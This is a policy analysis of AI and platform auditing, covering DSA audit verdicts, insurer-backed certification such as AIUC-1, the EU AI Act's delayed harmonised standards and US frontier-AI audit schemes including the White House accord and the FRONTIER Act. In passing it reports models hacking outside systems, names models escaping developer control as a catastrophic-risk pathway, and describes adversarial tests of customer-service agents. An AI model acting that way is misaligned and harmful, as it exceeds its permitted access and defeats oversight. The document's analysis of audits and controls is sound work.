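The specific duties seem to produce clearer verdicts. In 43 percent of reports in 2025, auditors gave a negative verdict on the duty to promptly tell people what was decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave an unusually large number of positive verdicts with comments on the systemic risk duties, which KPMG attributes to the duties' broad and subjective wording. Platforms may be worse at sending notices than at managing risk, but it is also easier to prove that a notice was late than that a risk assessment was inadequate.

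Auditors also disagreed about what to do while the Commission was investigating a platform. X's auditor gave it a negative overall verdict in 2025 because of the number of open investigations. Auditors for Facebook and Instagram cited the same reason for giving no overall verdict.

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in 2024 to give negative verdicts on systemic-risk duties. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation. It then hired BDO, which followed an industry group's guidance and gave no verdict on the duties under investigation.

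The law doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and FTI may have interpreted the duties differently from the Commission. But without settled criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether X replaced its auditor for making mistakes or for reaching inconvenient conclusions.

A third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of the reports, which should make inconsistencies like these easier to find.

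### Certifiers that write their own criteria

A certifier can also write the missing standard itself. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product tester, did this for fire safety. In 1893 insurers sent the engineer William Henry Merrill to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he used insurers' money to open the laboratory that became UL, where he tested electrical products. UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, after about nine years of testing.

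The insurers who backed UL in its early years had a strong reason to want accurate tests, because they paid for the damage if wiring the laboratory had approved later caught fire. After a fire, they could investigate, identify the product that caused it and ask for a stricter test. Because UL published its standards, other laboratories could eventually test products against them, and the US workplace safety agency now recognises several competing laboratories.

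The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched in 2025, is trying something similar with AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It combines checks of a company's procedures with tests of the agent. For a customer-service agent, testers might try to make it reveal another customer's address or promise a refund that the company does not offer. They repeat the tests at least every three months. AIUC revises the standard regularly and also offers insurance against losses that agents cause.

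AIUC-1 comes closer to a product standard than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because testers try to make the agent fail. Frequent retesting also suits a product that changes every few weeks. But an agent that resists one set of attacks may fail against a new attack, and the people who write the standard decide how many failures are acceptable.

Insurance could help correct bad certification criteria, but only if insurers see enough claims. Suppose each certified agent has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious claim in a given year, and each uncertified agent has a 4 percent chance. With 100 agents in each group, an insurer would expect two claims a year from the certified agents and four from the others. But in about one year in four, the certified group would have at least as many claims as the uncertified group, so the insurer could easily conclude that certification made no difference. With 1,000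 agents in each group, the chance of this happening in a given year falls below 1 percent.

Claims also reveal only the harms that someone can trace to an agent and make an insurer pay for. A wrongly promised refund leaves a record and has a price. If an agent gives thousands of people slightly misleading medical advice, most of them may never find out, and the insurer's costs won't rise. A company that sells both certificates and insurance may also want to certify as many customers as it can, especially before large claims arrive.

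Certification can therefore create its own standard most easily for common products whose failures are visible and costly to whoever sets the criteria. A regulator can take the place of insurers by studying individual cases and publishing its answers, as the FCC did for new radio equipment. The European Commission has begun to do this for online platforms. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on protecting minors, under which platforms can no longer rely only on users' stated ages. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that auditors will use these non-binding guidelines as a benchmark.

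New York City's audits have contributed much less to a standard. The city does not collect them centrally, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Researchers spent hundreds of hours finding results that a regulator could have required employers to submit.

### Why the UK started with people

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI audits: certifying the people who do them, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

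Certifying a method, such as a bias audit, could make results more consistent and give buyers a clearer idea of what they were buying. But most of the relevant standards are new and few firms use them. The government worried that certificates would imply a consensus that did not exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification can also take longer than the time between AI model releases. A 2021 survey found that certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, took an average of six months to a year, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in less than three months.

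Accreditors have a similar problem, because they need standards to assess audit firms against. The government thought accredited certification of management systems was the most feasible near-term option.

Training auditors is a safer investment while standards are unsettled. Someone who understands statistics, machine learning and the law can apply a new standard when it arrives, whereas a certificate loses its value when the method it covers becomes outdated. The government also found a shortage of such people and no clear route into the job. Even so, it thought it was too early to create a professional standard and a regulator.

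It instead planned a consortium to do the preparatory work. The consortium launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium has three tasks for its first year.

- Write a voluntary code of ethics.
- Describe the skills that different roles require.
- Work out what information auditors need from their clients.

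Professional certification may follow, probably starting with AI auditors.

Work on auditors' access to information could help even before there are better standards. Auditors told the government that companies often withhold information needed for an audit, such as training data. An auditor with access to that data can find a serious problem even if nobody has written a test for it.

However, professional training cannot make up for the lack of a pass mark. A qualified auditor should know to ask how many fractures the X-ray software misses and whether the patients in the test images resemble the hospital's, but still cannot look up how many missed fractures are too many.

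### Useful first steps or false assurance

Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex that a European Commission official called the first round of platform audits largely a success. The official said that many companies were already correcting problems and that a "loose" industry standard was emerging. Negative verdicts fell the following year, which seems to support this view. But the firms that count the verdicts also issue many of them, and auditors had mostly recommended clearer policies and better documentation, which a platform could adopt to improve its verdicts without making its users safer.

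The audits have been more clearly useful for the facts they made public. The Facebook report showed, for example, that a user could break certain rules six times in a year before the company treated the violations as "frequent". Holznagel considers that threshold surprisingly lenient. Once a company has published its threshold, regulators and researchers can argue for a stricter one, even if the auditor accepted the company's without question.

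Some companies have also overstated what their audits showed. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its New York audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

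Albert's subtler worry is that regulators and companies may settle for checking procedures because it is easier than finding out whether users are safer. Even FTI's critical audit of X mostly identified missing assessments and weak procedures. This would be less concerning if the Commission used the early reports to write more specific criteria, as it has started to do for minors.

On balance, checks of procedures are worth having when they expose missing safeguards or produce information that others can use, but they do not justify giving a product less scrutiny. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to use a management-system mark in a way that suggests the product is certified. PIP's implants, however, carried a CE mark based largely on audits of the company's quality system and a file on the product's design, even though their silicone did not meet quality standards. Patients could not tell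 from the mark that TÜV Rheinland had never had an implant inspected.

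## The EU AI Act and its late standards

High-risk AI systems sold in the EU will carry the CE mark, as PIP's implants did. The EU's AI Act describes in broad terms what these systems must achieve and relies on harmonised standards for the details, but nobody had written those standards when the Act became law in 2024. In July 2026, only one was out, and the EU postponed the high-risk requirements days before the first were due to apply.

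### What the standards were supposed to settle

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys and medical devices, and the high-risk rules can apply to AI that is a safety component of such a product.

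Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, including the "appropriate" level of robustness. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must also have a quality management system.

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards.

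Standards that the Commission cites in the Official Journal create a presumption of conformity, as they do for ordinary products such as kettles, so an authority that doubts a system built to them has to show that the system breaks the law. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without a standard, every provider has to invent its own way to prove compliance, and assessors have to judge evidence that they can hardly compare across cases.

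### Which providers may assess their own systems

Article 43 of the Act decides who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale.

1. **Biometric systems.** Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied the harmonised standards may choose between assessing the system itself and going to a notified body. The notified body would examine its quality management system and technical documentation.
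2. **Other uses in Annex III.** Under Article 43(2), the provider assesses its own system. This covers hiring, education and credit, among others.
3. **AI in regulated products.** Under Article 43(3), the check becomes part of the assessment that the product's own safety law requires. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards for all the AI requirements.

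The provider of a biometric system loses the choice in four cases, which the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out. It must use a notified body if:

- there are no harmonised standards and no common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can write itself;
- it has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist and it has not applied them;
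- the Commission has cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

| System | Standards exist and the provider applies them in full | Standards are missing or only partly applied |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system | Provider chooses self-assessment or a notified body | Notified body |
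| Hiring, credit, education and other listed uses | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in a regulated product | Product's usual procedure, including any right to self-assess | Product's usual procedure, without the right to self-assess |

When a standard is missing, the Act requires an outside check for face recognition, as the EU's rules for radio equipment do for radio products. A hiring tool needs no outside check, so its provider decides what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether the tool has achieved it. Late standards therefore leave most of the uses in Annex III without a common test or an outside assessor.

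### Three years of drafting

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the Act was published. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the committee missed its first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, and the committee missed that too.

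Delays like this are common. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith compares the AI standards with the late cybersecurity standards for radio equipment and with a cement standard whose revision has been under way for over a decade. He suggests that AI may be somewhat harder to standardize than cement.

In the autumn of 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. They stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, and they asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also made it possible to skip the formal vote that normally follows a draft's public enquiry, in which national members vote and comment. If the enquiry vote was positive, they could publish the draft and leave any comments for the next version,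 as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained.

The shortcut did not help EN 18286, the quality management standard, which was the first to reach that stage. The standard failed its enquiry in January 2026 because the countries in favour were too few and represented too small a share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee went through the disputed comments at a five-day meeting in London in March.

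A revised text passed the formal vote in June, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

### What is finished and what is not

EN 18286 applies to providers in every sector. It covers how an organisation sets up, runs and maintains its quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission wanted a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's.

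The new standard fits the law better but, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers the company's procedures and not its product. Following it would not let the provider of a face-recognition system assess its own product, because Article 43 makes self-assessment depend on standards for the system itself.

The table combines ETUC's account from February 2026 with a July list from Luxembourg's standards body, published in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). In October, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

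| Area | Standard | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission before the enquiry |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; an international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is in progress alongside it |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, formerly part of the logging document |
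| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, formerly part of the logging document |
| Accuracy and robustness | Numbered prEN 18229-2 until the logging document was split | Draft due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
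| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

JTC 21 is also working on methods for evaluating systems that interpret images (prEN 18281) and systems that process language (ISO/IEC 23282). These come closest to the test methods a laboratory would need.

### Why the standards are hard to write

Many AI systems give different answers to the same question, so two laboratories testing the same system may get different results. A hiring tool built on a language model might shortlist the same CV in seven runs out of ten. Engineers can force identical answers by fixing the random numbers, hardware and software versions, but the employer will not run the tool under those conditions.

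Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring stable measurements rather than identical outputs. A laboratory would first test the hiring tool under fixed conditions, then vary the wording of the CVs and the hardware, and report how much the share of wrongly rejected applicants changed. Two laboratories would agree if their figures fell within a stated margin. This looks workable, but somebody has to set the margin, and the benchmark research showed that the metrics for many properties are immature.

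The provider may also have bought its training data from someone else, with poor records of where the data came from. The standard has to define which model updates require a new assessment, and requiring one for every small update could be prohibitively expensive.

Setting limits is harder still because JTC 21 writes standards for all sectors at once. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that define what to measure and separate sector standards that set the thresholds. If JTC 21 takes that route, its standards will still be immature when they are finished, because a provider will be able to follow all of them and have no threshold to meet until a committee for hospitals or banks sets one.

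### Rights that resist a number

The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The European Commission (2025) conceded in a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that including these rights in a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards.

Discrimination shows why. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs that require a forklift licence, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have one. A tool that picks exactly the licence holders makes no mistakes, but it selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men. A tool that picks 40 men and 40 women selects both at the same rate, but it has to reject 10 men who have the licence and accept 10 women who don't.

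No tool can satisfy both a limit on errors and a limit on the gap in selection rates if the limits are strict enough. Choosing between them means deciding what equal treatment requires, and perhaps whether the employer should offer licence training instead. The draft standard on bias is meant to define measures and requirements for bias the provider did not intend. As those requirements become more precise, the committee makes more of this decision itself.

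### Who sits on the committee

That makes the committee's membership important. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, the group's concerns included transparency and the range of experts on JTC 21. The Commission had told the group that minutes and participant lists circulate only among participants. It said it could not publish the minutes because of copyright and data protection.

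The Commission defended the process by saying that rights and consumer groups, including ETUC, ANEC and 5Rights, take part much more than they do for other product safety laws. That may well be true, but taking part does not guarantee influence, and without minutes outsiders cannot see whose objections changed the text. A survey of the committee in spring 2025 drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, though its organisers could not guarantee that the answers were representative.

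On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Smith lists the committee's size and diversity among the reasons it has been slow to reach consensus. The small drafting groups of 2025 gave up some of that breadth for speed. They favour experts who have time to attend, and employees of large companies are more likely to have it than charity volunteers.

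### Too few authorities and notified bodies

Many countries were also late in setting up the national authorities that must examine and designate notified bodies before those bodies can assess AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's consultations found delays in naming both the authorities and the assessment bodies. Notified bodies that already check medical devices and other products must also show that they meet the Act's conditions on independence and competence before they take on AI.

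The two delays made each other worse. Without standards, every provider of a biometric system would have needed a notified body from August 2026, when they were scarce. A provider that could not find one would have had no lawful way to put a new system on the market. Missing standards also make designation harder, just as they make accreditation harder.

The Commission proposed to let assessment bodies apply once through a single procedure, which would reduce paperwork but would not increase the number of people who understand both machine learning and conformity assessment. Some governments also wanted more time to prepare. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland asked for further thought on a German suggestion to extend the deadline for national supervisory structures.

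### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so that the high-risk rules would start a set period after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, cites late standards and late national arrangements as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

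| Systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Date adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after tools are available, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after tools are available, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley, a law firm, notes that the law did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot or the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Both began to apply in August 2026. Most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law.

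### The case for waiting and the case against

Businesses argued that they could not show compliance with requirements that nobody had made precise. A company that built its own method in 2026 might have had to replace it when the standard came out. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, a wide range that suggests the estimate is rough. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

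Civil society groups disputed the need for a delay, and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to it. If a faulty hiring tool rejects someone in 2027, that person can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the provider will not yet have had to test the tool for bias or keep the logs that might prove the fault.

The delay can also have effects after it ends. As Cooley explains, if a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems. Frequent updates will probably end many of these exemptions, though providers will have an incentive to call their updates minor.

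Under the Commission's proposal, a later date might have reduced the pressure on the committee, JTC 21, to finish the standards. Finishing early would have brought the obligations forward, so companies with experts on the committee could have worked slowly to delay them by up to 16 months. Fixed dates remove that incentive. They also mean that the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready, unless the EU postpones them again.

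The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal about eight and a half months after the standard's enquiry closed. At that pace, another standard's enquiry would have to close by mid-March 2027 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. To give companies the six months the Commission originally intended, the enquiry would have had to close by mid-September 2026. A draft that wins its enquiry vote could skip the formal vote and move faster, but standards on more controversial subjects, such as bias, could easily take longer.

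On balance, a delay was justified for biometric systems, which might otherwise have had no route to the market. It is harder to justify for hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III, whose providers could have assessed themselves with or without standards. The EU could have applied the simpler duties, such as keeping logs and documenting tests, to these providers on time and postponed only the duties that depend on a threshold.

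### Common specifications and guidelines

If the standards are late again, or neglect fundamental rights, the Commission can write common specifications. Under Article 43, these work much like harmonised standards, so a provider that applies them may assess its own biometric system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has recommended using them to cover rights and safety concerns that the standards leave out. The Institute considers JTC 21's standards oriented towards procedures and documents, so it also suggested a benchmarking institute to answer questions that the committee avoids.

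Common specifications would leave political choices, such as the choice between two ideas of equal treatment, to a public institution, where they belong. They would not make the technical problems easier. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission whether it would use common specifications to replace deficient standards, and whether it has the in-house expertise to review the standards it receives. If the Commission lacks that expertise, it would also struggle to write technical requirements such as robustness tests.

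Guidelines are quicker to produce than standards, but the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes, only explain how to tell whether a system is high-risk. They don't give criteria for judging whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and following them creates no presumption of conformity.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

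General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act, and its obligations have applied since August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, but a developer that follows the code gets no presumption of conformity.

The code covers "systemic risk" from the most capable models, meaning harm on a very large scale. Many of its commitments concern how the developer organises its work. Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, give those people enough staff and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this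 commitment using legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist. Even with the checklist, two auditors could disagree about whether a company's attitude to risk is healthy.

Developers who sign the code also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. If they find nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

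The exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but the developer decides who counts as qualified. The developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. If an evaluator reported that a model helped testers with four of ten steps towards a dangerous pathogen, the developer would decide whether four is too many.

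## Outside audits of frontier AI before standards settle

American developers of frontier AI also largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House to bring in outside auditors, and a bill in Congress would make audits compulsory for large developers. Neither the promise nor the bill sets a test that a model must pass. The table compares the main federal schemes.

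| Scheme | Who audits | Against what criteria | Who approves the auditor | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The company | The company fixes the problem, overseen by a committee of its board |
| Government testing agreements (voluntary) | A federal agency, CAISI | CAISI's own tests | No approval needed | The developer decides what to do |
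| Federal review framework (voluntary) | Federal government | Unpublished | No approval needed | Unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Third party hired by the developer | The developer's own safety framework | The developer, within rules on competence and conflicts of interest | A published report and possible fines |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Private organisation with a federal licence | The organisation's own methods, applied to a broad legal test | Department of Commerce | Recommended corrections, or a government order in an emergency |

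### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Each company agreed to four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
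2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

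The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). As with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, each company sets its own targets, so a company with lax targets can get as good a report as one with strict targets.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also does not define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI audits and has certified Anthropic's management system, so it would benefit from rules that favour established auditors. But the gap is real, and her proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and disclosure of commercial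 ties, would help, although they would not determine what counts as a safe model.

The board committee could help when managers ignore bad news, because an auditor who reports to the board can bypass them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. However, the four layers don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so customers and regulators may never learn of a warning that the board also ignores.

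The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the commitments into law may make sense, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

### Government tests and an unpublished framework

The US government already tests some models before release. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced that CAISI, its centre for AI standards, had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Agreements made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI may also assess models after release and do related research.

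CAISI also drafts guidance on how to run evaluations, so it can use what it learns from unreleased models to improve the methods other testers will later follow. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release.

A second federal scheme is harder to assess. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House discussed it with leading AI companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only selected companies would know the details. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation,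 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

There are good reasons to keep some test material secret. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might show an attacker which steps are hardest, and developers could train their models on any published questions. But the government could hide the questions and still publish which risks it tests for, how it scores the answers and what happens after a bad result.

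Outside certifiers cannot openly apply criteria they are not allowed to see. The government could show the criteria in confidence to a few certifiers, who could then test models against them. But customers would not know what the certificate meant, and a second laboratory could not repeat the test without the same permission. The FCC, by contrast, published its answers to difficult questions about radio equipment so that every certifier could use them.

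### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York has a similar law.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. It is the only one of the three states' measures that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June, DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign the bill soon.

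The Great American AI Act, a federal draft published that month, adopted the Illinois idea and would have expanded it considerably, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The draft also became part of the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as one of the most contested questions in the field. If Congress overrides the state laws and requires a weaker audit or none, developers could face less outside scrutiny than Illinois intended.

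### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill includes two kinds of audit and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A large developer that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed the framework. The auditor would not need a licence but would have to show competence in frontier AI safety. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

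A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

1. A would-be verifier sends the Department of Commerce a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods. The department licenses it only if it finds every part of the plan adequate.
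2. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to the staff, records and systems it needs.
3. The verifier reports at least every six months, sending its report to the department and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that response.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
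6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Sending the report to both sides at once makes it harder for a developer to get an unwelcome finding softened before officials see it. The department may also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's results, similar to the rechecks that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

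### Benefits that outweigh catastrophe

The bill's main weakness is the test verifiers must apply. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

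Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and that the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of the accident at 1 percent, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and passes the model. The other puts it at 10 percent, for an expected loss of $100 billion, and fails it. The verdict changes at 5 percent, and no existing test can measure the probability of an unprecedented accident that precisely. The formula also lets a more useful model carry more risk, even if the people who benefit aren't the ones in danger.

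The department could narrow these disagreements, because the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for assessments. But before licensing a verifier, officials must find that its methods are adequate to ensure acceptable risk, so they would need a view on the same question that verifiers are supposed to help answer. The bill lets the department form expert panels to advise on licences, and its decisions would depend heavily on the quality of that advice.

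A bad verdict doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Under the bill, a very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the government about its response. Later regulations would determine when the developer must make the recommended corrections. But breaking its own published framework is a violation that can bring fines of the same size.

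The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that a verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without such protection, a small firm might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But the bill also protects verifiers who are negligent. A French court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP breast implants, and under a rule like this one the victims would probably have lost.

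The system would also take time to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If that licence came three months after the rules, the deadline would fall about 21 months after the bill became law. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, AI time horizons would double almost six times before then.

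The computing threshold could also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous future model could fall below the threshold, which the department can raise but not lower.

### Audits against a developer's own policy

The accord and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit both check whether a company keeps its commitments. Such an audit can be rigorous even without a technical standard, because the company's policy supplies the criteria.

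Suppose a developer's policy contains three promises.

- Before each release, it will test whether the model can break into 20 simulated computer networks.
- It will hold back any model that breaks into more than five without human help.
- It will let no more than 30 employees copy the model's weights.

An auditor can check the test logs, compare their dates with the release date and count the people with access to the weights. They can also check that the company tested the version it released, not an earlier one with stronger safeguards. If staff skipped the tests to meet a deadline, a competent auditor should find out.

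The auditor cannot tell from this work whether five is the right limit or whether the simulated networks resemble real ones. Comparing companies' audit results could even be misleading. This developer could release a model that breaks into four networks and pass, while a competitor that promised a limit of two would fail for releasing a model that breaks into three, even though that model did worse at hacking.

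Companies therefore have a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. A developer that promises to "consider" test results before a release can hardly fail an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that materially changes its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons, so it could raise its limit from five to ten just before a release and explain why afterwards. Federal minimum requirements for frameworks could prevent the emptiest promises, but someone would still have to set the limit.

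These audits are most useful to people who already know what they want from a developer. An insurer that considers a limit of five acceptable can use the audit to check whether the company stayed within it. The audit is less useful to a customer who doesn't know what the limit means, because it shows only whether the company did what it said it would.

### Public testing first

While standards are scarce, public bodies could test the most dangerous capabilities themselves and hand over routine checks later. Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work by type of audit. The tester's level of access to the model matters a great deal. In a black-box evaluation, testers send the model requests and read its answers. In a white-box evaluation, they can examine or change its internal workings, and a grey-box evaluation gives them partial access.

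| Type of audit | Example | Recommended auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether the safety team can delay a release | Private, under public oversight |
| Security | Whether former employees can still copy the weights | Private, under public oversight |
| Black-box evaluation | Whether the model answers a set of dangerous questions | Private, under public oversight |
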